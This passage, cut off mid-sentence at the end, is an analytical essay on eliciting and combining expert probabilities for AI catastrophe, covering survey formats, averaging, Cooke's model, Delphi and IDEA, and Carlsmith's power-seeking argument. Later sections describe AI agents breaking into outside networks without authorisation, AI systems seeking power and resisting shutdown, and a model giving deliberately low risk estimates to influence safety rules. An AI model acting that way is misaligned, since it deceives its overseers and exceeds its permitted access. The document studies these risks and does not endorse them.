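Most surveys ask for percentages, which are awkward for very small probabilities. A person who considers something extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest whole number above zero. Someone dividing 100 points among five levels may not think to use decimals. One Delphi participant wondered how much the tendency to change estimates by round numbers, such as 5 or 10 points, reflected bias.

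An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the way a survey asks for a probability can make an enormous difference. Some respondents gave the probability of human extinction caused by AI as a percentage. Others gave it as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, after seeing examples of unlikely events and their odds. The odds group's estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. A full factor of a million would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

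New evidence about AI could not explain such a gap, because the groups differed only in how they answered. Many respondents evidently had no settled probability in mind and worked one out from whatever the question offered. Those in the percentage group probably looked for a small number and stopped at one or a few per cent. In the odds group, the examples may have shown respondents how small a probability can be, but may also have drawn their answers towards the odds listed, an effect Falconer and colleagues call anchoring. An organiser could separate the effect of the answer format from that of the examples by using four groups: percentages and odds, each with and without examples.

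Very low answers can be as careless as high ones. The asteroid that wiped out most of the dinosaurs struck 66 million years ago. One such impact in that time amounts to a chance of about 1 in 660,000 per century. Someone who gives AI a 1 in 20 million chance of causing human extinction this century rates that outcome about 30 times less likely than such an impact. A few people may believe this after careful thought, but it is hard to imagine most respondents defending it.

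Odds with examples are still the better answer scale for any danger that may be less likely than 1%. They let a respondent distinguish 1 in 200 from 1 in 200,000, which whole percentages don't allow and which matters greatly for expected harm. But the examples must cover the full range of possible answers, because examples that are all as rare as death by lightning encourage tiny estimates. Coin tosses would be more neutral. The chance of five heads in a row is about 1 in 32, of ten about 1 in 1,000, and of twenty about 1 in a million. An expert who considers an AI catastrophe likely would also need examples above 50%.

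Percentages work well enough for estimates of 10% or more. It may be best to let respondents answer either as a percentage or as "1 in N", then show them their answer in both formats. A specialist who typed 1% would see "1 in 100, a little less likely than six heads in a row" and could correct the answer if that seemed far too high or too low.

With another method, experts don't have to state numbers. Falconer and colleagues describe an interview in which an expert chooses between betting on the event and betting on the coloured section of a wheel. The interviewer changes the size of the section until the expert finds the two bets equally attractive, and the section's share of the wheel then gives the probability. This could help with a danger that an expert considers about 20% likely. For a chance of 1 in 10,000, however, the section would cover less than a twentieth of a degree, which is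 too small to see. Bets on human extinction have the further problem that nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

### Three ways to average

The organisers then have to combine the answers. Suppose that five experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 30%. The median (the middle answer) is 1%, and the mean (the sum divided by five) is 8.2%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 0.9%. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. An analyst multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back into a probability.

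A newspaper could accurately report that these experts see a 1% risk or an 8% risk, depending on whether it used the median or the mean. The two averages are so far apart because the experts' answers differ by up to a factor of 3,000. If the answers had ranged from 4% to 6%, both averages would have been about 5%.

The three averages also respond differently when one expert changes an answer:

| Change | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
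|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| 30% becomes 60% | 1% | 14.2% | 1.1% |
| 1% becomes 5% | 5% | 9.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% becomes 0.0001% | 1% | 8.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% becomes 0% | 1% | 8.2% | 0% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the highest answers. In the example, the two most worried experts account for 97% of it, and the most sceptical expert could divide their estimate by a hundred without visibly changing the mean. This can be a weakness, because a single careless answer of 90% would dominate the result. It can also be reasonable, because if a government has no idea which of the five experts is right and gives each an equal chance, the laws of probability require it to use the mean. A one-in-five chance that the true risk is 30% adds 6 percentage points to the mean, however confident the other experts are that the risk is low.

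The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five experts are trying to measure the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, because their errors then tend to cancel out. Changing one answer from 0.01% to 0.1% noticeably raises the geometric mean but barely changes the arithmetic mean. However, a single answer of exactly zero makes the whole result zero, so analysts have to exclude such answers or replace them with a small number, and their choice of that number can determine the result.

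The median protects best against careless answers at either extreme, and it describes a typical respondent fairly well, but it is a poor guide to expected harm when opinions are divided. If three of five experts say 0.1% and the other two say 50%, the median is 0.1%, and a government that relied on it would ignore the two who said 50%.

Saeri and colleagues reported means for the chance of a catastrophe. This suited their scale because each participant's answers for the five levels add up to 100%, and so do the means, whereas medians may not. But a typical participant may not have answered close to the mean of 21.5%, which would also result if a fifth of the group had said 95% and the rest about 3%. The researchers report that participants disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the median may well be lower. In the newest AI Impacts survey, which also found wide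 disagreement, the mean was almost twice the median.

Organisers should choose their average before they see the answers, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterwards. A government comparing expected harm has good reason to use the mean, if someone has checked the highest answers for misunderstandings of details such as the $20 billion threshold. When comparing surveys, the type of average matters less than using the same one for each. The Delphi team has published its data, so an analyst could calculate the medians and compare them with the forecasting panel's, though the thresholds would still differ.

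## Structured elicitation: test questions, weighting and discussion

An ordinary mean or median gives every expert equal weight, although some are much better than others at judging how much they don't know. The organiser of a structured elicitation can test the experts and give more weight to those who do well. The organiser can also let all the experts compare evidence and revise their answers before anyone calculates an average.

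### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known way of weighting experts. The organiser first asks the experts test questions from their own field, often about ten, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. For each quantity, an expert gives three values, judging that the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. The expert therefore gives a 90% chance that the true value lies between the first and the third.

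These ranges often reveal overconfidence. Falconer and colleagues cite experiments in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% ranges contained the true value.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. To measure how far an expert's results depart from this, the organiser calculates

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + … + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)],

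where N is the number of test questions, p is the share of true values that each bin should contain, and s is the share it did contain. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score below 0.05 means that bad luck would rarely explain such a poor match.

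An expert could do well on this score by giving uselessly wide ranges. With ten questions, someone whose ranges never missed could still score about 0.55. Cooke therefore added an information score, which rewards narrow ranges. The organiser sets a background range for each question, wide enough to include the truth and every expert's values with 10% to spare at each end, and calculates

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + … + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄),

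where r is the share of the background range that each bin takes up. The average over all test questions is the expert's information score.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight, and the organiser chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast its best score on the test questions.

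Suppose only two experts on a panel pass the cut-off. Each has answered ten test questions, always placing the median in the middle of the background range.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in the four bins | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2, 3, 3, 2 |
| T | 0.89 | 6.22 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Width of 90% range, as a share of the background range | 60% | 20% |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
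| Calibration × information | 0.187 | 0.116 |
| Weight | 62% | 38% |

B's ranges missed the true answer twice as often as A's, but B still gets considerable weight because B's ranges were much narrower. If A puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and B puts it at 10%, the weighted mean is 4.4%, compared with 5.5% under equal weights.

Suppose one more true value had fallen below B's range instead of just inside it. B's calibration score would drop to 0.014 and B's weight to 8%, or to zero if the cut-off were higher. The combined estimate of the disaster's risk would be 1.7%, less than half what it was, because of a single test question about something else.

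Ten questions are too few to support such large differences in weight. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a calculation that an organiser would need 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration.

### Do the weights improve forecasts?

Organisers have good reason to test experts. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that 75.1% of 453 experts in a different set of 45 studies had a calibration score below 0.05.

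It is less clear how much the weights help. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80% of each study's test questions and tried them on the rest. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the studies.

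In these comparisons, each forecast's score was its calibration multiplied by its information. Performance weights did worse on calibration alone, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. They scored higher overall because their forecasts were narrower. For a government that wants to know how bad a disaster could be, a range that is too narrow may be worse than one that is too wide.

Other researchers found weaker evidence for performance weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Clemen found them ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none across 40. Both left out one test question at a time and predicted its answer with weights based on the others. Colson and Cooke object that leaving out a question raises the weight of whoever answered it badly.

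Critics also have a fair complaint about the earliest comparisons. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these comparisons measured performance with Cooke's own formula and tested the weights on the same questions used to set them. The later studies test the weights on separate questions but still measure performance with Cooke's formula.

Asking for ranges may matter more than weighting. Cooke and colleagues also compared single best guesses with the true values, and found that averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. An organiser can therefore get most of the improvement by asking for ranges, without writing any test questions.

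In Calleo's simulations, performance weights without a cut-off gave forecasts that scored 14% to 19% better than equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, which left almost all the weight with one or two experts, the results ranged from 6% better to 1% worse.

Calleo is mainly concerned that the answers to test questions often share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 questions were about the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in different parts of the world. A global surge in terrorism could have made a well-calibrated expert wrong about many regions at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 independent ones, though the figure depends on how the analyst models the connections between them. An AI survey could easily have the same problem. Ten test questions about AI systems' scores in mathematics and programming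 would mostly measure whether an expert had foreseen rapid progress.

### Procedures that use discussion

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts meet with a trained facilitator and try to agree on a single probability distribution. Williams and colleagues describe the steps.

| Step | Problem it should reduce |
|---|---|
| Experts practise on a toy problem | Unfamiliarity with probabilities |
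| They declare their interests, expertise and evidence | Motivational bias, meaning a personal stake in the answer, and reliance on whatever comes to mind first |
| Each privately gives a minimum and maximum, then a median and quartiles | Anchoring on a best guess, overconfidence and pressure from the group |
| The group compares the answers and discusses why they differ | Misunderstandings, and evidence known to only one expert |
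| The group agrees on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion | Attachment to one's own position |
| The facilitator spells out what the agreed distribution implies, and the group corrects it | Answers that don't fit together |

Williams and colleagues tried SHELF and Cooke's model with three specialists in motor neurone disease, using ten test questions. SHELF did best on two of three accuracy measures and Cooke's model on the third. SHELF had an advantage, however, because the experts had already answered the same questions alone.

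One expert in this study received no weight under Cooke's model, largely because of unusual answers to four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without those questions, that expert would have received the largest weight, 45%. When the group discussed the questions, the experts' views moved closer together. A facilitator may notice that someone has misread a scale, but under a formula the mistake counts as ignorance. This matters for surveys of AI risk, where asking for odds instead of percentages can change answers enormously.

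Discussion can also make a group too confident. The SHELF distributions were narrower than the others, which could mean that the experts had learned from each other or had become overconfident together. Junior experts may also defer to a famous colleague in a face-to-face meeting.

A Delphi study reduces experts' deference to one another by keeping their answers anonymous. Experts answer alone in the first round, then read one another's reasons and revise their answers, either for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers settle. Reading other people's reasons can remind an expert of overlooked evidence, so it should reduce availability bias. But experts may move towards the middle answer simply because it is the middle. With an unprecedented threat, an organiser can't tell from growing agreement whether the group has come closer to the truth.

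The IDEA protocol combines features of both procedures:

1. **Investigate.** Experts study the question alone. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. Giving the extremes first should reduce anchoring, and stating their confidence should reduce overconfidence.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names and asks what could explain the differences. This exposes misunderstandings and gaps in the evidence.
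3. **Estimate.** Experts revise their answers privately, so nobody has to accept a compromise.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the answers mathematically, so the most persuasive speaker doesn't decide the result.

For AI catastrophe, IDEA seems the best starting point. It lets a computer scientist and a terrorism expert correct each other's mistakes without hiding any disagreement that remains.

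### From ordinary quantities to catastrophes

Performance weights are useful for catastrophes only if experts who do well on test questions also judge catastrophes well. Part of this assumption has support, because some experts are consistently better than others at judging uncertainty, at least across questions in the same study. Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the answers among the members of each panel and found that the real differences between experts were far too large to be due to chance.

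Governments and scientists have used structured elicitation for several dangers outside AI. The European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used Cooke's model for nuclear safety in the 1990s. Scientists on the Caribbean island of Montserrat used it during a volcanic eruption that lasted from 1995 to 2018. In a 2018 study of the world's ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions.

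The volcano is the most favourable case because experts made judgements repeatedly while the eruption continued, which gave researchers plenty of data on their performance. Nobody will know for decades how good the ice-sheet experts' long-range estimates were, and severe reactor accidents are too rare to provide a useful score. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers seldom observe the quantities that an elicitation is meant to estimate. The 42 wins in 49 studies therefore show that weights based on some test questions help to predict the answers to others, but not that the weights improve estimates of disasters.

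Experts' accuracy on test questions is more likely to carry over to a disaster when both involve the same mechanism. An expert who can estimate how much ice a glacier lost last year uses some of the same physics that would govern its collapse, though a collapse could also involve processes that no one has measured. For AI misuse, a survey organiser could ask about recent cyberattacks. Loss of control is the hardest case, because someone who accurately predicts AI companies' revenue or their models' test scores may know nothing useful about how a system would evade its operators.

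Even ordinary research can run into this problem. Williams and colleagues consulted experts who had helped to collect all the data on a new diagnostic test, so the test questions had to be about existing methods.

Test questions with 90% ranges also reveal little about how well experts judge very small probabilities. They can show that the true answer falls outside an expert's ranges more often than the expected one time in ten, but not whether a chance the expert put at 1 in 1,000 should have been 1 in 100.

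An actual failure may not resolve the uncertainty either. Falconer and colleagues note that a company will probably change its security system after a breach, so earlier estimates may no longer apply. The same would be true if an AI company changed its safeguards after an incident.

An organiser should use equal weights for the main estimate of AI risk and performance weights as a check. The choice hardly matters if the two results are close, but if they are far apart, the organiser can look at which test questions caused the difference and whether those questions are relevant to the danger. The most relevant questions would ask experts to predict the results of safety experiments before publication, such as how often an AI system escapes from a closed test network.

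### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Experts may put little effort into a forecast if no one will ever score it. Researchers have devised ways to reward careful or honest answers without waiting for an outcome.

In reciprocal scoring, the organiser randomly divides respondents into groups and rewards each person for predicting the other group's typical answer. If people expect the others to study the evidence carefully, their best strategy is to do the same. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,284 people made ten forecasts. Those under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than people who received no reward for accuracy. They spent as much time and consulted as many sources as people scored against real outcomes, and were slightly, but not significantly, less accurate.

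According to the paper, the experiment was closer to scoring people against an independent stand-in for the truth than to letting two groups score each other. The forecasts could also be checked against what happened, so the experiment does not show how the method would work for an AI catastrophe.

Reciprocal scoring can reward a shared error. Suppose an expert has good evidence for a 5% risk but expects the other group to say 1%. The expert earns more by answering 1%, and the organiser never learns about the evidence. In the persuasion tournament, which used a similar rule, the prizes for explanations gave such experts a reason to share their evidence.

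The Bayesian truth serum, proposed by Dražen Prelec in 2004, rewards honesty instead of agreement. As *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) explains, each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how many others will choose each answer. One part of the score rewards accurate predictions. The other rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

score for an answer = ln(actual share / average predicted share).

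Suppose that 20% of experts say the risk of AI catastrophe by 2050 is above 5%, although everyone predicted that only 10% would say so. That answer scores ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.69, while the opposite answer scores ln(0.8/0.9), or about −0.12. People tend to think their own view is more common than others think it is, so if everyone else answers honestly, each expert can expect to score best by doing the same.

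The truth serum will reward an honest but mistaken belief if a flawed argument has persuaded more experts than their colleagues realise. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a proof that the method can fail to make honesty the best strategy in groups of three, and notes that scores have no lower limit when someone predicts a share of exactly 0% or 100%. A related method called peer prediction avoids some of the truth serum's drawbacks but needs historical data, according to *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013), and there is none for AI catastrophe.

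A third approach links the long-term question to a short-term indicator. Suppose that an expert gives a 20% chance that an AI system will escape from a secure test network by 2028. She puts the risk of a later catastrophe at 6% if it does and 1% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate should then be

0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%.

If the expert had earlier said 5%, the organiser can ask her to resolve the contradiction. In 2028 the organiser can score her 20% forecast, and she has already said what her new estimate would be for either result.

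Unlike the other two methods, indicator questions use real outcomes to reward accuracy about the near future. But the 6% and 1% estimates remain untested. Organisers may also choose indicators that are easy to measure but have little connection to the danger.

### Language models as substitute experts

Several projects applied these procedures to AI risk in 2025 and 2026, including the large Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the IDEA protocol to estimate how much language models would help people cause harm. The same experts make all the estimates in a scenario because many of the estimates depend on each other. The paper also includes a simulated Delphi study in which language models act as the experts.

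Simulated experts are attractive because few people understand both AI and, for example, biological weapons, and the time of those who do is expensive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed alternatives to human subject experts. Participants thought that superforecasters could match subject experts on some questions, but were unsure whether this would hold for highly technical ones. Some were uneasy about simulated experts because there is little evidence that their estimates are valid, though there was strong interest in testing them.

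Some studies have found that language models' risk estimates correlate highly with those of human experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which uses language models as a Delphi panel, cites an earlier study where the correlation was only moderate and the models' ratings had a positive bias. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the estimates are accurate, because the two sets would still correlate perfectly if models gave every risk ten times the probability that humans did. Human experts also disagree so much about AI catastrophe that a model that matches one group will contradict another.

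A panel of models is also less diverse than it looks, because models are trained on much of the same text and ten of them may repeat the same popular argument. Jackson and colleagues cite research in which models' answers were biased towards well-documented contexts and inconsistent from one model to another. That bias is a problem for dangers that have never happened, which are poorly documented almost by definition.

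Organisers can use Cooke's test questions to find unreliable models. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports that performance weights helped most when a panel included poor models. When all the models were strong, simple averages and majority votes were competitive. As with human experts, though, a model's score on such questions is weak evidence of how well it judges catastrophes.

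Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when AI systems estimate the dangers of AI. This matters most for loss of control, because a model that pursued its own goals might deliberately give a low estimate if it could tell that its answers would influence safety rules. A human panel would not have this conflict of interest, so organisers who use language models should have people make the final estimates for loss of control. The models could still summarise evidence, suggest scenarios and point out contradictions in the experts' answers.

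## Breaking AI misuse and loss of control into steps that can be judged

Test questions, weights and discussion can improve experts' answers, but only if the experts are thinking about the same event. Asked about "AI catastrophe", one expert may picture terrorists with an engineered virus, another an AI system that escapes its operators, and a third a software error that cuts off power to several countries. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel also thought smaller AI disasters could have many causes, including military systems, the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, cyberattacks and infrastructure errors.

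A single percentage combines these dangers, although they depend on different facts and call for different precautions. A survey organiser can ask about AI misuse and loss of control separately, and divide each into steps. Experts can then apply each piece of evidence to the step it concerns, and the organiser can see which steps they disagree about.

### Overlapping categories

Saeri and colleagues chose their 24 categories of AI risk from a list whose makers had tried to avoid overlap. But "dangerous capabilities" includes misuse as well as misalignment and accidents, so it overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both.

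Participants' comments confirm this. One justified a rating for dangerous capabilities by citing the AI-enhanced drones that soldiers deliberately use in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Another, writing about misaligned AI, feared that AI systems themselves would carry out long and sophisticated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The same power cut could therefore count under three headings, depending on who or what started it and how a participant read the definitions.

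The overlap makes it hard to combine the specialists' estimates for the two categories, 21.5% and 21.0%. If every catastrophe they had in mind fitted both categories, the chance of at least one would be about 21.5%. If none fitted both and no two could happen together, it would be 42.5%. A government trying to lower these risks also wouldn't know whether to spend more on catching terrorists or on monitoring AI systems.

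Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad because participants had a lot to rate. They point out that "weapons and cyberattacks" ranges from states that build autonomous weapons to individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. A survey with only two AI questions can be more precise.

### The steps of an attack

For AI misuse to cause a catastrophe, five things have to happen:

1. An AI system that could help with an attack on this scale is available to people who might want to carry one out.
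2. Somebody with access to it tries.
3. The attempt gets past the safeguards, such as the AI company's filters, suppliers' checks on customers, and the police.
4. The attack works.
5. The harm reaches the survey's severity threshold.

If p₁ to p₅ are the probabilities of these steps, each on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, then

probability of catastrophe = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅.

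Multiplying invented values of 60%, 50%, 20%, 30% and 10% gives a result of 0.18%. If better safeguards cut the third value from 20% to 5%, the result would fall to 0.045%. News that terrorists had lost interest in AI would change only the second value.

The formula covers one attempt, but there could be many. In the example, an attempt has a 0.6% chance of getting past the safeguards, working and reaching the threshold. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one does so would be 11%, which would raise the overall probability from 0.18% to 3.4%. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because a trick that defeats a company's filters once will probably work again until the company fixes the problem. Attempts would then tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of at least one success would be below 11%. An organiser can avoid these complications by asking for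 the chance that at least one attempt completes each step.

Some steps leave records long before any catastrophe. Americans and others reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The trend can reveal whether AI is helping more criminals attempt fraud and succeed, but fraud on this scale does not show that they could kill a million people.

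Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies a similar chain to a single danger, an epidemic started deliberately by one person or a very small group. The model runs from the number of people with the means and intent, through their chances of success, to the number of deaths. Righetti estimates the risk at 0.15% a year without advanced AI help, and about 1.0% if AI systems gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning and nobody added safeguards. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

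The British risk register scores the likelihood of malicious acts over two years. On its scale, Righetti's figures would raise such an attack from a 2 to a 3. But the 90% range around the 1.0% estimate runs from 0.15% to 13%, which covers three or four scores. Dividing the question into steps shows which ones contribute most of the uncertainty, although it does not remove it.

### The 2025 panel on biological risk

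The most detailed expert forecasts for these steps come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In this 2025 study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, had acquired certain abilities by early 2026.

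| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test about solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI companies prevent users from tricking their models into giving forbidden help, and the law requires companies that sell synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. According to these medians, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This estimate is useful to a government because officials can influence safeguards but can do little about how quickly AI improves.

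The median estimate in the table is slightly lower for an AI system that enabled half of all non-experts to make a virus than for one that had only done well on a test, even though the first would seem more dangerous. The difference may be due to chance, since the panel was small. Experts may also have taken the test result as a sign that AI could help skilled attackers, who worry them more than beginners do.

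Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025. The experts' estimate for 2028 should now be 1.5% if a high score on the test means that AI is equally good at helping people in a laboratory, but a later experiment gives reason to doubt that it does.

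The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models from mid-2025. In the internet-only group, 6.6% completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2% in the group that also had AI, a difference that could easily be chance. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 superforecasters and biology experts had given median predictions of 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI.

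Forecasters had therefore underestimated how soon AI would do well on the test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory. These errors affect different steps and push the final estimate in opposite directions, so a single question about epidemics could have hidden both. The virologists, who knew most about laboratory work, made the least accurate predictions (30% and 40%) and the superforecasters the most accurate (8% and 16%), though the groups were small.

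The experiment's result offers only limited reassurance, because only about nine people across both groups completed all the tasks. The experiment could therefore have missed a modest benefit from AI, and newer models may help more. The forecasters seem to have agreed. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

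Parry and colleagues also asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate for an outbreak rose to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in novices' success thus roughly doubled the estimated risk, which is plausible because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

"Human-caused" in this survey includes laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, so the 0.3% is not an estimate of misuse. The rise that experts expect when AI gains a new ability is closer to an estimate of AI misuse, but it could include accidents by well-meaning people whom AI had helped.

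### Six premises for loss of control

Loss of control needs a different chain of steps, because no human attacker has to choose a target. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divides one version of this danger into six premises. He starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system whose goal was to maximise a company's profits, for instance, could pursue it better with more money, more computers and no risk of being switched off. If its goals conflicted with people's, it might therefore resist their attempts to stop it. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread.

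He gives each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that make plans, understand how to gain power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use such systems. | 80% | 52% |
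| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use. | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, such as more than $1 trillion in total. | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% |

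The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and hopes mainly that the numbers will make disagreements more productive. A sceptic might accept his first four probabilities but give the fifth premise only 1%, because governments would surely respond to a trillion dollars of damage. The total would then be 0.13%, close to the sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. A different sceptic could get the same total by doubting that anyone will build such systems by 2070. New evidence about how governments respond to AI failures should matter a great deal to the first sceptic and much less to the second.

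Carlsmith did not expect every large failure to end in catastrophe. On his figures, there is about a 14% chance that AI systems seek power and do great damage, but people recover in more than half of those cases. He thinks serious failures could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or sign treaties. As a precedent, he mentions that several countries cut back on nuclear power after well-known accidents.

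In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. He did not explain in his short note which premises he had revised, but the revisions need not have been large. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 10 percentage points would bring the overall estimate to 12%, and lowering each by 10 points would bring it to 1.8%. Few people could confidently defend 40% over 50% for premises like these, so 5% and 10% are best treated as much the same answer.

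### What the 2026 incidents are evidence for

In July 2026 news emerged that AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside organisations' computers without authorisation during tests. The incidents support some of Carlsmith's premises much more than others.

| Part of the argument | What the incidents support | What remains unobserved |
|---|---|---|
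| Capable systems | Agents can carry out difficult technical tasks on real networks. | Whether AI can outplan people in business, politics or war |
| Incentives | Companies are willing to build agents and let them act with some independence. | Whether companies would keep using them after a far worse failure |
| Difficulty of building safe systems | Existing training and restrictions did not always keep agents within their authorised scope. | How often agents stay within it, and whether better methods would be cheap |
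| Harmful power-seeking | Agents gained access that nobody had given them. | Whether agents would seek lasting power, and damage anywhere near $1 trillion |
| Permanent loss of human power | Very little, since none of the incidents grew into a catastrophe | Whether people could stop a much more capable system |
| Existential catastrophe | Nothing | What AI systems would do with lasting power |

The incidents are also relevant to AI misuse. If an agent can break into a real organisation's network when nobody intended it to, a criminal could probably use a similar agent to break into one deliberately. But the incidents provide no evidence about how many criminals would try, how well filters would stop them or whether a break-in could lead to mass deaths.

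One incident can raise the probability of one premise and lower that of another. Suppose an expert starts with Carlsmith's numbers and considers such an incident twice as likely if safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the third premise should rise from 40% to 57%, which raises the total from 5.1% to 7.3%. The expert may also be reassured that the incident did not get out of hand, and consider this outcome 1.5 times as likely if people can contain large failures. The fifth premise then falls from 40% to 31%, and the total falls back to 5.6%. A survey that recorded only the total would make it look as though the expert had learned almost nothing.

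The second adjustment is somewhat questionable because today's agents may be much easier to contain than more capable ones. In 2021, Carlsmith thought it plausible that failures would become steadily more serious while people still managed to correct them, but he gave several reasons why this might not last. AI could improve too fast for people to learn from each failure. Safer methods could cost more, so that cautious companies fall behind careless ones. A system with long-term goals might behave well until misbehaving had a good chance of success. In that case, several years without serious failures after 2026 would be weak evidence that the problem had gone away.

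### How dividing a question can distort the answer

Dividing a question into parts can change the answer even without new evidence. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler argued in 1994 that people tend to give an event a higher probability when its possible forms are listed separately, an effect known as unpacking. For example, an expert might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 at 3%. If the organiser asked separately about cyberattacks, engineered diseases, runaway systems and all other causes, the same expert might answer 1.5%, 1.5%, 1% and 1%, or 5% in total. The higher figure could be better if the list reminded the expert of a danger they had overlooked. But an organiser who kept adding items could push the total far too high.

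Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can, however, make a risk look too low. If each of ten steps has a 99% chance, the whole chain has a chance of about 90%. If experts are reluctant to sound so sure and write 90% for each step, the result falls to about 35%. An organiser who wanted a reassuring result could get one by adding steps.

The total will also be too low if experts judge each step as though they knew nothing about the earlier ones. Imagine that an expert considers two kinds of world equally likely. In one, AI is hard to control and each of five steps has an 80% chance. In the other, AI is easy to control and each step has a 20% chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying 50% by itself five times gives 3%. The correct answer is

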